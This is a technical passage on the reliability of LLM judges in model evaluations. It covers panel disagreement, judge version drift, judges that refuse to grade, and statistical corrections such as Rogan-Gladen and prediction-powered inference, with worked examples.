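Small models on a judging panel can agree very little. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch meant to restore safe behaviour in models that other developers had modified. Their judges were Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and the main labels on open-ended prompts were safety refusals and compliance, not abstentions. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the 275,966 rows they judged. Agreement between pairs ranged from 36.2% to 53.5%.

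By the limit given earlier, the judges' average accuracy can't have been above 73%. The rates also imply that all three judges gave different labels on about 6% of rows. On those rows, the label was chosen by a fixed order of priority based on the judges' size. Han and Takahashi treat the disagreement as a sign of difficult material and argue that two votes against one still produce a usable label. That might be true if the two were usually right, but there were no human labels to check this.

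The paper's own results give reasons to doubt the panel's grades. Grading the same responses with one judge at a time sometimes changed the patch's measured effect on safety from an improvement to a decline. The majority also labelled some replies as compliance although they opened with an apology and a refusal. The paper describes the size of its effects as only a rough guide, which seems right. The panel combines three conflicting answers into one, but it doesn't show which answer is correct.

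### Dropping disputed items

Another option is to keep only the items on which the judges agree, as Ackerman did in *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, a study of metacognition (the ability to assess one's own knowledge). In its main experiment, a model earns points for its team by answering a question or passing it to a teammate. A model that can assess its own knowledge should pass on the questions it would get wrong.

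For questions from SimpleQA, a program accepted answers that exactly matched the reference answer. Three different language models judged the rest, and the study excluded any trial on which they did not reach consensus. Three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so "consensus" presumably meant unanimity, unless the judges could also return a third label. The follow-up report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, used a panel for SimpleQA and a short-answer version of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that are normally multiple-choice.

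Dropping disputed items makes the remaining labels more consistent, but the remaining items are no longer a fair sample. The disputed items are hedges, partial answers and replies that correct the question and then answer it anyway, which are the replies a self-knowledge evaluation most needs to grade. Judges rarely disagree about replies such as "I don't know" or "It was established in 1962."

Suppose two models each get 1,000 questions about invented names, and each abstains on 600 and invents an answer to the other 400. One model states all its invented answers plainly, while the other hedges 100 of them. If the judges disagree on 60 of the hedged answers and the evaluators drop those, the hedging model's failure rate falls from 40% to 340/940, or 36.2%, while the other model's stays at 40%. The hedging model then looks better, although both invented answers equally often.

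In Ackerman's experiments, some of this bias probably cancels out, because the main result compares a model's accuracy in the game with its accuracy on the same questions beforehand. It would cancel fully only if the judges disagreed about similar answers in both conditions. The exclusions are also one-sided. The program accepts exact matches automatically, so the study can drop only answers worded differently from the reference, which are wrong more often. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* doesn't say how many trials it excluded, so the effect is hard to estimate.

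Grading errors could also explain some of the difference between question formats. In the follow-up, 8 of 11 models improved their accuracy by passing on questions from the multiple-choice GPQA, but only 2 did so on SimpleQA, which asks for short answers. Multiple-choice answers don't need a judge, while errors in grading short answers would weaken the measured link between what a model knew and what it chose to pass on. This is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because judges usually match short answers to references well.

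It is safer to keep the disputed items. Evaluators can report how many there are for each tested model and calculate the score twice, once counting all of them as failures and once counting none. The hedging model's failure rate would then be between 34% and 40%, a range that includes both its true rate and the other model's 40%. If the range is too wide to support a conclusion, people can label the disputed items, which in this example would mean reading 60 replies instead of 1,000.

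## Closed judges compared with open-weight judges

Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight judge and run it again years later, which they can't do with a closed judge. The best closed judges are more accurate on some difficult material, but several open-weight models have done just as well at matching answers to references.

### Agreement with people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 open-weight and 11 closed models as judges. Three people graded 1,994 answers against references, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1. Each model graded the same answers twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time, and its score was the average of the two.

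To reach the top tier, a judge had to pass two tests. Its scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 judges managed. Han and colleagues then compared its kappa with the three people to the kappas the people had with each other:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ is the average human kappa and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is its spread. A judge passed if $z$ was above −1, and 27 did.

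| Closed judge | Kappa | z | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | 0.90 | yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 | 0.41 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.777 | −0.17 | yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.769 | −0.44 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 | −0.44 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | −1.55 | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.727 | −1.72 | no |
| GPT-4 | 0.723 | −1.73 | no |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.720 | −1.85 | no |
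| GPT-4o mini | 0.709 | −2.16 | no |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.703 | −2.52 | no |

Five of the 11 closed judges and 22 of the 43 open-weight ones reached the top tier. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. At −1.96, a threshold Han and colleagues also considered, 9 closed judges and 24 open-weight ones would pass. The open-weight group also includes models with as few as 1 billion parameters, which would be expected to do poorly.

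Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, had the highest kappa at 0.813, barely above GPT-4.5, the best closed judge. Han and colleagues call Mixtral and three other open-weight judges "super-consistent" because their $z$ was above 1. The name is misleading because it refers to agreement with people, not to whether a judge repeats its own grades. Every judge had a reference answer, so the study provides little evidence about grading without one.

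Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human labels. GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B had the same average kappa, 0.28, on tasks with categories. On tasks with rating scales, GPT-4o had a slightly higher average rank correlation, 0.50 against 0.43. The differences between tasks were much larger. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on one test of instruction following but −0.24 on a set of safety judgements, where it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. This supports their advice to check any judge, closed or open-weight, on the task at hand.

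The case for closed judges is stronger on hard items. On JudgeBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate than Llama 3.3 70B. An evaluator without reference answers may therefore need the most capable judge available. But good references can make up for much of the difference, as Krumdick and colleagues found with a small Qwen model. A small judge may also be enough for recognising abstentions, since *AbstentionBench* chose one with 8 billion parameters.

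### What closed access changes

| Limitation | What can happen to a published score | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced updates | scores from before and after the update aren't comparable | record the exact version and the dates; regrade a fixed set of replies regularly |
| Retired versions | nobody can repeat the grading or add a new model on the same terms | keep every reply, so that a new judge can regrade all the models |
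| Hidden instructions and filters | the judge applies a rule that isn't in the published prompt, or returns no grade | save the raw output; test the judge on replies with known labels |
| Limited token probabilities | a borderline label looks the same as a certain one | repeat the grading and record how often each label appears |
| Variation at temperature 0 | the same replies get a slightly different score next time | report the spread over several runs |
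| Refusals to grade | the score leaves out replies that may be unlike the rest | report refusals for each tested model and give a range |

Token probabilities show how close a judge came to choosing a different label. A judge might return "True" for two answers, but with a probability of 99% for the first and 51% for the second. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open-weight judge. If a closed service withholds them, researchers can only estimate them roughly by grading the same answer repeatedly. After 20 runs, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

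An open-weight judge avoids most of these problems only if researchers run a saved copy themselves. If they use it through a hosting company, that company can also update the software, add a filter or withdraw the model.

### Updates and retired versions

Bavaresco and colleagues object to closed judges because providers may retrain or retire them at any time, which can make later comparisons invalid or impossible. For example, the best closed judge in *Judge's Verdict* was the preview of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI shut down on 14 July 2025, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. The study appeared that October, so outsiders could no longer repeat its test of that judge.

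OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It scheduled GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best judges in the study by Thakur and colleagues, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's page of shutdown dates lists two for one GPT-4 preview, and a user replying to the company's *Deprecation notice* reported that the model was already unavailable on the earlier date.

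A new judge can grade very differently from the one it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 hosted judges score 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1,000, and compared five pairs of older and newer models.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
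| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Both judges in each pair scored the same essays, so differences between essays didn't cause the changes. If a school had switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good classes, the second class would have scored 133 points lower. Checking the judges' correlation with human scores would hardly have helped the school detect this, because the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. Labels for clear abstentions should change less than essay scores, but labels for hedges could shift in the same way.

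During the study, Claude Sonnet 4's provider restricted it as a legacy model, and Sunkavalli lost access before the English essays were scored. He had been having the judges regrade 12 essays at intervals to detect changes, and all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed. The same checks found no hidden change in the nine judges used for the comparisons while they scored the Portuguese essays. This offers limited reassurance because the scoring took only a short time, and a provider could update a model months later.

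Changing to a new version of an open-weight judge can be just as disruptive. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used fixed copies of three pairs of open-weight models to score research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, and 59% of the top 30% selection changed from version 3.1. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so the fault was in how it turned its assessments into scores. Researchers who had kept version 3.1 could go back to it, which may be impossible with a closed judge.

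Zhang and Yang describe the score that version $v$ gives to item $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

where $z(x)$ is a list of assessments on separate criteria, $w_v$ is the weight given to each, $b_v$ is an offset and $g_v$ converts the result to the scoring scale. If only the offset changes, the judge becomes more lenient or more severe but keeps the items in order, so evaluators can adjust the scores. If the weights change, some items swap places, and the evaluators need to regrade the old ones. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, as it did for Mistral, almost everything gets the same score and the new judge is unusable. They propose checking which of these has happened with about 200 test calls before using a new version.

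When a model's score falls, evaluators also need to know whether the model or the judge changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the judge repeatedly grade a fixed set of replies that people have labelled, so any new gap between its grades and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats a significance test each time a new grade arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li swapped the judges deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often providers make silent updates.

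The fixed set needs to be large enough to detect changes in the judge. Sunkavalli could usually detect four of the five changes by regrading 20 essays, but needed about 100 to detect the smallest change. Yes-or-no labels carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so they need a larger set. If an update made a judge label an additional 5% of replies as abstentions, an average of one label would change in a set of 20, and about ten in a set of 200.

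Keeping a judge's weights the same doesn't guarantee the same accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the material it grades changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on stronger models' responses lost accuracy when grading weaker models' responses. A saved judge makes old results repeatable, but evaluators still have to check it on each new model they test.

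### Variation at temperature 0

Setting a hosted judge's temperature to zero doesn't always make its grades repeatable, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* found for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Sunkavalli's study, one judge gave identical scores every time at temperature 0, but roughly 40% to 55% of the variation between repeated scores remained for the mid-priced and premium judges. The service also had no setting for a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

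Grades vary between runs more for individual replies than for averages. For each of the 11 judges that Sunkavalli could still test, the average score at temperature 0 was within 9 points of the average at 0.7. So a published abstention rate may barely change between runs even if some individual labels do. Researchers who run an open-weight judge themselves can fix the seed, software and hardware, and usually get the same labels again.

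### When a judge declines to grade

A judge may refuse to grade a reply it treats as sensitive, or a provider's filter may block the request. Open-weight judges also refuse to grade some replies. Bavaresco and colleagues found especially few valid grades on toxicity and safety tasks. On medical material, many models gave explanations instead of grades, which matters for self-knowledge evaluations that include medical questions.

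The easiest response is to leave these items out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) adopted this rule in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a study of whether models say that they are being tested. They had GPT-5.4 grade 30,000 responses from 0 to 100, and they treated any refusal as a missing score and excluded it from the statistics. The rule apparently removed nothing, because the judge always returned a whole number and the results cover all 3,000 responses from each of the ten model versions.

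The same rule could distort a score if the judge did refuse. Suppose 700 of a tested model's 1,000 replies are appropriate. The judge declines to grade 100 replies about drugs and medicines, only 20 of which are appropriate, and grades the other 900 correctly.

| Treatment of the 100 ungraded replies | Published score |
|---|---|
| Correct labels from people | 70.0% |
| Leave them out | 75.6% |
| Give them random labels | about 73% |
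| Count them all as inappropriate | 68.0% |
| Count them all as appropriate | 78.0% |

The error from leaving them out is

$$s_g - s = m(s_g - s_m)$$

where $s$ is the true score, $s_g$ is the score on graded replies, $s_m$ is the score on ungraded ones and $m$ is the share that the judge didn't grade. It is zero only if the judge graded everything or the tested model did equally well on both groups. Since refusals tend to cluster in sensitive subjects, equal performance is unlikely. Rankings can also change if the judge declines more of one model's replies than another's.

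Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid grades with randomly drawn labels so that every judge had the same number of grades. This penalises a judge for failing to answer, which is reasonable when comparing judges. But when the judge's grades are used to score a tested model, the random labels make part of the score unrelated to the model's replies. In Li's study, a few items blocked by the judge's content filter kept their earlier scores, which could hide a change in how the judge would grade them.

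It is better for evaluators to send the ungraded replies to another judge or a person. If they don't, they can report a range (here 68% to 78%), as they would for items a panel disputes, along with the number of refusals for each tested model.

Heidari and colleagues' results also show why a judge's prompt needs to be saved along with its weights. On post-trained versions of the Olmo 3 models, GPT-5.4 gave 57–67% of responses a score above zero with the 0–100 prompt, but only 3–6% with a more detailed 0–3 prompt. The researchers published both prompts, so readers can see that the detailed one excluded ordinary reasoning about instructions. They didn't compare either set of grades with human labels.

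### Cost

A powerful closed judge can be expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* page lists $75 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1. At 600 input tokens per grade, the figure Li uses, input for 100,000 grades would cost $4,500 with GPT-4.5 and $120 with GPT-4.1. Both judges reached the top tier in *Judge's Verdict*, so paying more for GPT-4.5 would have brought little benefit on that task.

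Researchers can run an open-weight judge without paying per token, but they need hardware. Grading millions of replies with a small model can be very cheap, while grading only a few thousand with a large one may cost more than using a closed service.

Evaluators who need a closed judge for hard items can also grade the same replies with a saved copy of an open-weight judge. If the provider later withdraws the closed judge, evaluators can still use the open-weight judge to compare old and new models, at least on the items it grades well.

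## How grading errors change the reported score

Evaluators who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work out how its mistakes will change the score. Let $\theta$ be a model's true abstention rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge flags the abstentions it detects and also some answers that it mistakes for abstentions, so on average it reports

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

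Suppose a model abstains on 40 of 100 questions, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.96, close to the figures for the larger judges in *AbstentionBench*. On average, the judge correctly flags 30 of the 40 abstentions and wrongly flags 2.4 of the other 60 replies, so the reported abstention rate is 32.4%.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

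$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here that is 0.284/0.71, which recovers the true rate of 40%. The formula works only if $q_0 + q_1$ is greater than 1, which means the judge does better than guessing. If the sum is barely above 1, the denominator is close to 0, so a small mistake in either error rate produces a large one in the result.

The same judge can make a score too high or too low, depending on how often the model abstains.

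| True abstention rate | Rate the judge reports | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | +4.0 |
| 10% | 11.1% | +1.1 |
| 40% | 32.4% | −7.6 |
| 80% | 60.8% | −19.2 |

The two kinds of grading error cancel out when the true abstention rate is 13.8%. The errors also shrink every gap between models to 71% of its real size, so if one model abstains 20 percentage points more often than another, the reported gap is only 14.2 points.

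Grading more replies doesn't correct for the judge's errors. With 5,000 replies, the usual 95% interval around a reported score of 32.4% would run from 31.1% to 33.7%, even though the true score is 40%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The usual interval almost never contained the true score, except at a few true scores where the judge's errors nearly cancelled. They then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction, with error rates estimated from 200 labelled examples, and widened the interval to allow for the uncertainty in those rates. The new interval contained the true score about 95% of the time.

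### When the judge's errors differ between models

Correcting every model's score with the same error rates can make a comparison worse. Suppose two models both abstain on 40% of questions, but one writes "I don't know" and the other tends to write something vaguer. The judge detects 90% of the first model's abstentions and 60% of the second's, with a specificity of 0.96 for both.

| | Plain model | Vague model | Gap (points) |
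|---|---|---|---|
| True abstention rate | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Rate the judge reports | 38.4% | 26.4% | 12.0 |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity of 0.75 | 48.5% | 31.5% | 16.9 |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The pooled correction subtracts the same amount from both models' scores and divides the results by 0.71. This multiplies the gap between the scores by 1.41, whether or not the gap is real. The correction never changes the order of the models, so the corrected ranking is no more credible than the original.

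Grading errors can differ between tested models. The fixed rules that Şenol and colleagues tested understated restraint by about 6 points for Claude models and 17 points for the others. Evaluators therefore need human labels for each tested model, or at least for each family of models that word their abstentions the same way. *AbstentionBench* used its judge to grade 20 models but checked it on replies from only two.

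Error rates can also depend on the type of reply. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a similar extension of its method. Grouping replies makes the assumption of equal errors more plausible, but each group needs its own labels.

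### A study that applied one correction to every model

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested whether models admit to being AI when a prompt gives them a human profession and someone asks how they acquired their expertise. Sixteen open-weight models produced 19,200 responses in 4,800 conversations. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the tested models, also judged whether each response disclosed that it came from an AI. By its labels, the models disclosed this in at least 99.8% of responses without a professional role, but in only 36.2% with one.

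Diep checked the judge by labelling 200 responses himself without seeing its labels. He and the judge agreed on 95.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.908. By his labels, the judge wrongly marked 7 of the 87 non-disclosures as disclosures and missed 2 of the 113 disclosures. The 200 responses came from 16 models, and about 12 per model is too few to estimate the judge's error rates for any one model.

Diep then drew 10,000 pairs of plausible error rates based on these counts and put each pair through the Rogan-Gladen formula, using the same pair for every model and role. The average false-positive rate was 9.0% and the average false-negative rate was 2.6%. When the models played a neurosurgeon, the judge had found disclosure in 3.8% of replies to the first question, so the correction gives

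$$\frac{0.038 - 0.090}{1 - 0.090 - 0.026} \approx -5.9\%$$

A negative rate is impossible, so the published analysis replaces it with zero. It is more useful to conclude that 9% is the wrong false-positive rate for these replies, because a judge with that rate would have flagged about 9% of them even if no model had disclosed anything. The error is even clearer for the models playing a small business owner. The judge flagged only 0.6% of their first replies, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 0.6%.

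One likely reason for the mismatch is that Diep chose the sample partly by the judge's labels, aiming for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses within each professional role. Where disclosure was rare, this would have greatly overrepresented flagged responses, including any false positives.

The first version of the paper concluded that its main findings were robust to judge error. In the current version, Diep says that the analysis doesn't test whether errors differ between groups, and he treats the uncorrected rates as the main results. The large contrast between neutral and professional prompts is still convincing, because judge error could explain it only if the judge missed most disclosures in one condition and almost none in the other. Small differences between models are much less certain.

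The correction also can't fix a mistake in what the judge receives. For two models, some of the texts sent to the judge had included the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Diep replaced those responses and corrected the judge's prompt, and the rate for one of the two, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 33.3% to 17.6% between versions. Several things changed at once, so we can't attribute the whole fall to removing the reasoning. But correcting the old figure with the shared error rates would have lowered it only to about 27%.

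### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators can also correct a score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's average over many replies and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a small sample:

$$\hat\theta_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(z_j - f_j)$$

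Here $f$ is the judge's label and $z$ is the human label, each 1 for an abstention and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of replies graded only by the judge, and $m$ is the number graded by both the judge and people. If the judge's labels give an abstention rate of 32.4% and the human-labelled sample shows that this is 7.6 points too low, the corrected estimate is 40%.

The variance of this estimate is

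$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(z-f)}{m}$$

The first term becomes negligible when the judge grades thousands of replies. The human labels alone would give a variance of $\text{Var}(z)/m$, so the judge narrows the interval if $\text{Var}(z-f)$ is smaller than $\text{Var}(z)$. In the example with a true rate of 40%, the judge and the people disagree on 12.4% of replies, so $\text{Var}(z-f)$ is about 0.118, while $\text{Var}(z)$ is 0.24. The evaluators therefore need about half as many human labels for the same margin of error.

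The same judge would not help with a model that abstains on only 5% of questions. It would disagree with people on about 5% of replies, and $\text{Var}(z-f)$ would be 0.050, slightly more than the 0.048 for human labels alone, so the interval would be a little wider. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids most of this loss by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

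Poor judges save few labels, even when their scores are given the best weight. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings and found that the best calibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Calibration removed nearly all of the average bias, but so did replacing every score with a constant. An average can therefore be right even if the judge provides no useful information about individual responses. Savings in labels were limited, as one would expect from such weak predictions.

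### Reusing an old validation sample

Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the human-labeled sample as in the replies being scored. This holds, apart from chance differences, if the sample is drawn at random from those replies, but it can fail if evaluators reuse labels collected for another model's replies.

For example, an old sample might come from a model that abstained on only 10% of questions. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the judge's abstention rate for that sample would be 1.1 points too high. Subtracting 1.1 points from the new model's 32.4% gives 31.3%, which is further from the true 40%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 40%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common abstentions are. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where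 the true score was 50% and the labelled sample's score ranged from 25% to 75%.

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason. The reason is good when evaluators have to reuse old labels, but weaker when they can label a fresh random sample from each model. The correction still assumes that the judge's error rates carry over from the old model to the new one. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, that may be false if the judge responds to length or style, and new models often differ from old ones in both.

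### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller.

With plenty of judge labels and the best possible weighting, evaluators still need a share $1-\rho^2$ of the human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Suppose the tested model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. The judge is most useful if all of its mistakes are rejections of right answers. Even then, $\rho^2$ is only 0.44, so evaluators still need 56% of the human labels. If half of the mistakes are acceptances of wrong answers, they need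 80%. When the tested model and the judge have the same accuracy $a$, and $a$ is above one half, the smallest share evaluators can need is $1/(2a)$, which approaches one half as $a$ approaches 1.

The limit matters most when an older judge grades a stronger model's factual answers without reference answers. It may not apply when the judge has good reference answers or only has to recognise abstentions, because the judge's accuracy then depends much less on whether it could answer the questions itself. In the example with a 40% abstention rate, the best weighting would save about 55% of the labels, slightly more than the limit would allow.

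Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with ignoring the judge and having people label the same number of replies. Their formula implies that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can give a narrower interval, and even then only for true scores near 50%. They tested seven judges on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

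In tests on Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates GPT-4.1-mini gave all six tested models. But the corrected 95% intervals spanned 18 to 27 points, too wide to distinguish models of similar strength.

### Drawing the human sample

The simplest design is to have people label a random sample of each model's replies without seeing the judge's labels or the model's name. At least two people should label each reply and resolve their disagreements. Every correction described here treats the human labels as correct, so any mistakes in them will affect the corrected score.

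If a model gives several replies in one conversation, evaluators should sample whole conversations and account for the grouping when they calculate the margin of error. For example, the four answers in each of Diep's conversations shared a history, so they were not independent observations.

Choosing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies distorts the error rates, although it finds more abstentions. Suppose the judge flags 324 of 1,000 replies, of which 300 are abstentions, and misses another 100 abstentions among the 676 it doesn't flag. People then label 100 replies from each group.

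| | Sample of 100 flagged | Sample of 100 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions, on average | 92.6 | 14.8 |
| Other replies, on average | 7.4 | 85.2 |

Used without adjustment, these counts give a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 92%, but the true figures are 75% and 96%. With the incorrect estimates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an abstention rate of 31.2%, which is further from the true 40% than the judge's uncorrected 32.4%.

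Weighting each group by its real size fixes this:

$$0.324 \times 0.926 + 0.676 \times 0.148 = 0.40$$

Oversampling is therefore safe as long as evaluators record how likely each response was to be chosen. Diep couldn't establish those probabilities for the final dataset from his files, so he reports the agreement without weights and doesn't claim it applies to all the responses.

For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the labels unevenly between true abstentions and other replies. Evaluators first label a small pilot sample, such as ten of each kind, and then aim for

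$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

where $m_1$ is the number of labelled abstentions and $m_0$ is the number of other labelled replies. With 300 labels and the judge from the earlier example, this gives about 164 abstentions and 136 other replies, where a random sample would contain about 120 and 180. The margin of error falls only from 5.0 to 4.7 points. There is also a practical problem, because nobody knows which replies are abstentions until people have labelled them. A random sample is usually worth the slightly wider interval.

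### How large the sample should be

The number of labels evaluators need depends on the margin of error they can accept. The table assumes the same judge, a true abstention rate of 40% and a very large number of judge labels. Its numbers are for one tested model.

| 95% margin of error | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 370 | 300 | 180 |
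| ±3 points | 1,020 | 830 | 500 |
| ±2 points | 2,300 | 1,870 | 1,140 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Even with prediction-powered inference, an evaluation of 14 models would need about 2,500 labels in total for a margin of 5 points on each model. Forty labels per model, the number in the study by Şenol and colleagues, would give a margin of about 11 points with this judge.

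Schemes with more labels need more human-labelled items because evaluators have more error rates to estimate. Two labels have two error rates, but four (answer, hedge, abstention and correction) have 12, because the judge can mistake each label for any of the other three. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-label scale with 1,000 items and 200 human labels. Adjusting for the judge's errors reduced one category's estimated count from 312 to 265, when the true count was 250. In another category, the estimate fell from 322 to 280, when the true count was 300, so it was almost as far off in the other direction. These are averages over only ten runs, so chance may explain the remaining errors, but they show how unstable the adjustment becomes when some categories have few human labels.

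To see how the calculation works, suppose a judge grades 5,000 of a model's replies and flags 1,620, or 32.4%. People label another 300 replies, drawn at random from the same model, and the judge grades those too. People find 120 abstentions, of which the judge missed 30, and the judge wrongly flags 7 of the other 180. The prediction-powered estimate is

$$0.324 + \frac{30-7}{300} = 0.401$$

The judge and the people disagree on 37 of the 300 replies, so the variance of the difference is $37/300 - (23/300)^2 = 0.117$. The 95% margin of error is

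$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.324 \times 0.676}{5000} + \frac{0.117}{300}} = 0.041$$

The interval therefore runs from 36.0% to 44.2%. The other methods give these results from the same data:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 32.4% | 31.1%–33.7% |
| Human labels alone | 40.0% | 34.5%–45.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 40.1% | 34.8%–45.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40.1% | 36.0%–44.2% |

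The uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, and it is the only one that doesn't contain the true rate.

Comparing two models takes more labels than scoring one. If each model has its own sample of 300 labeled replies and a margin of 4.1 points, the margin for the difference is about 5.8 points. A gap of 3 points between their corrected scores could easily be due to chance, even if the judge had graded millions of replies from each model.
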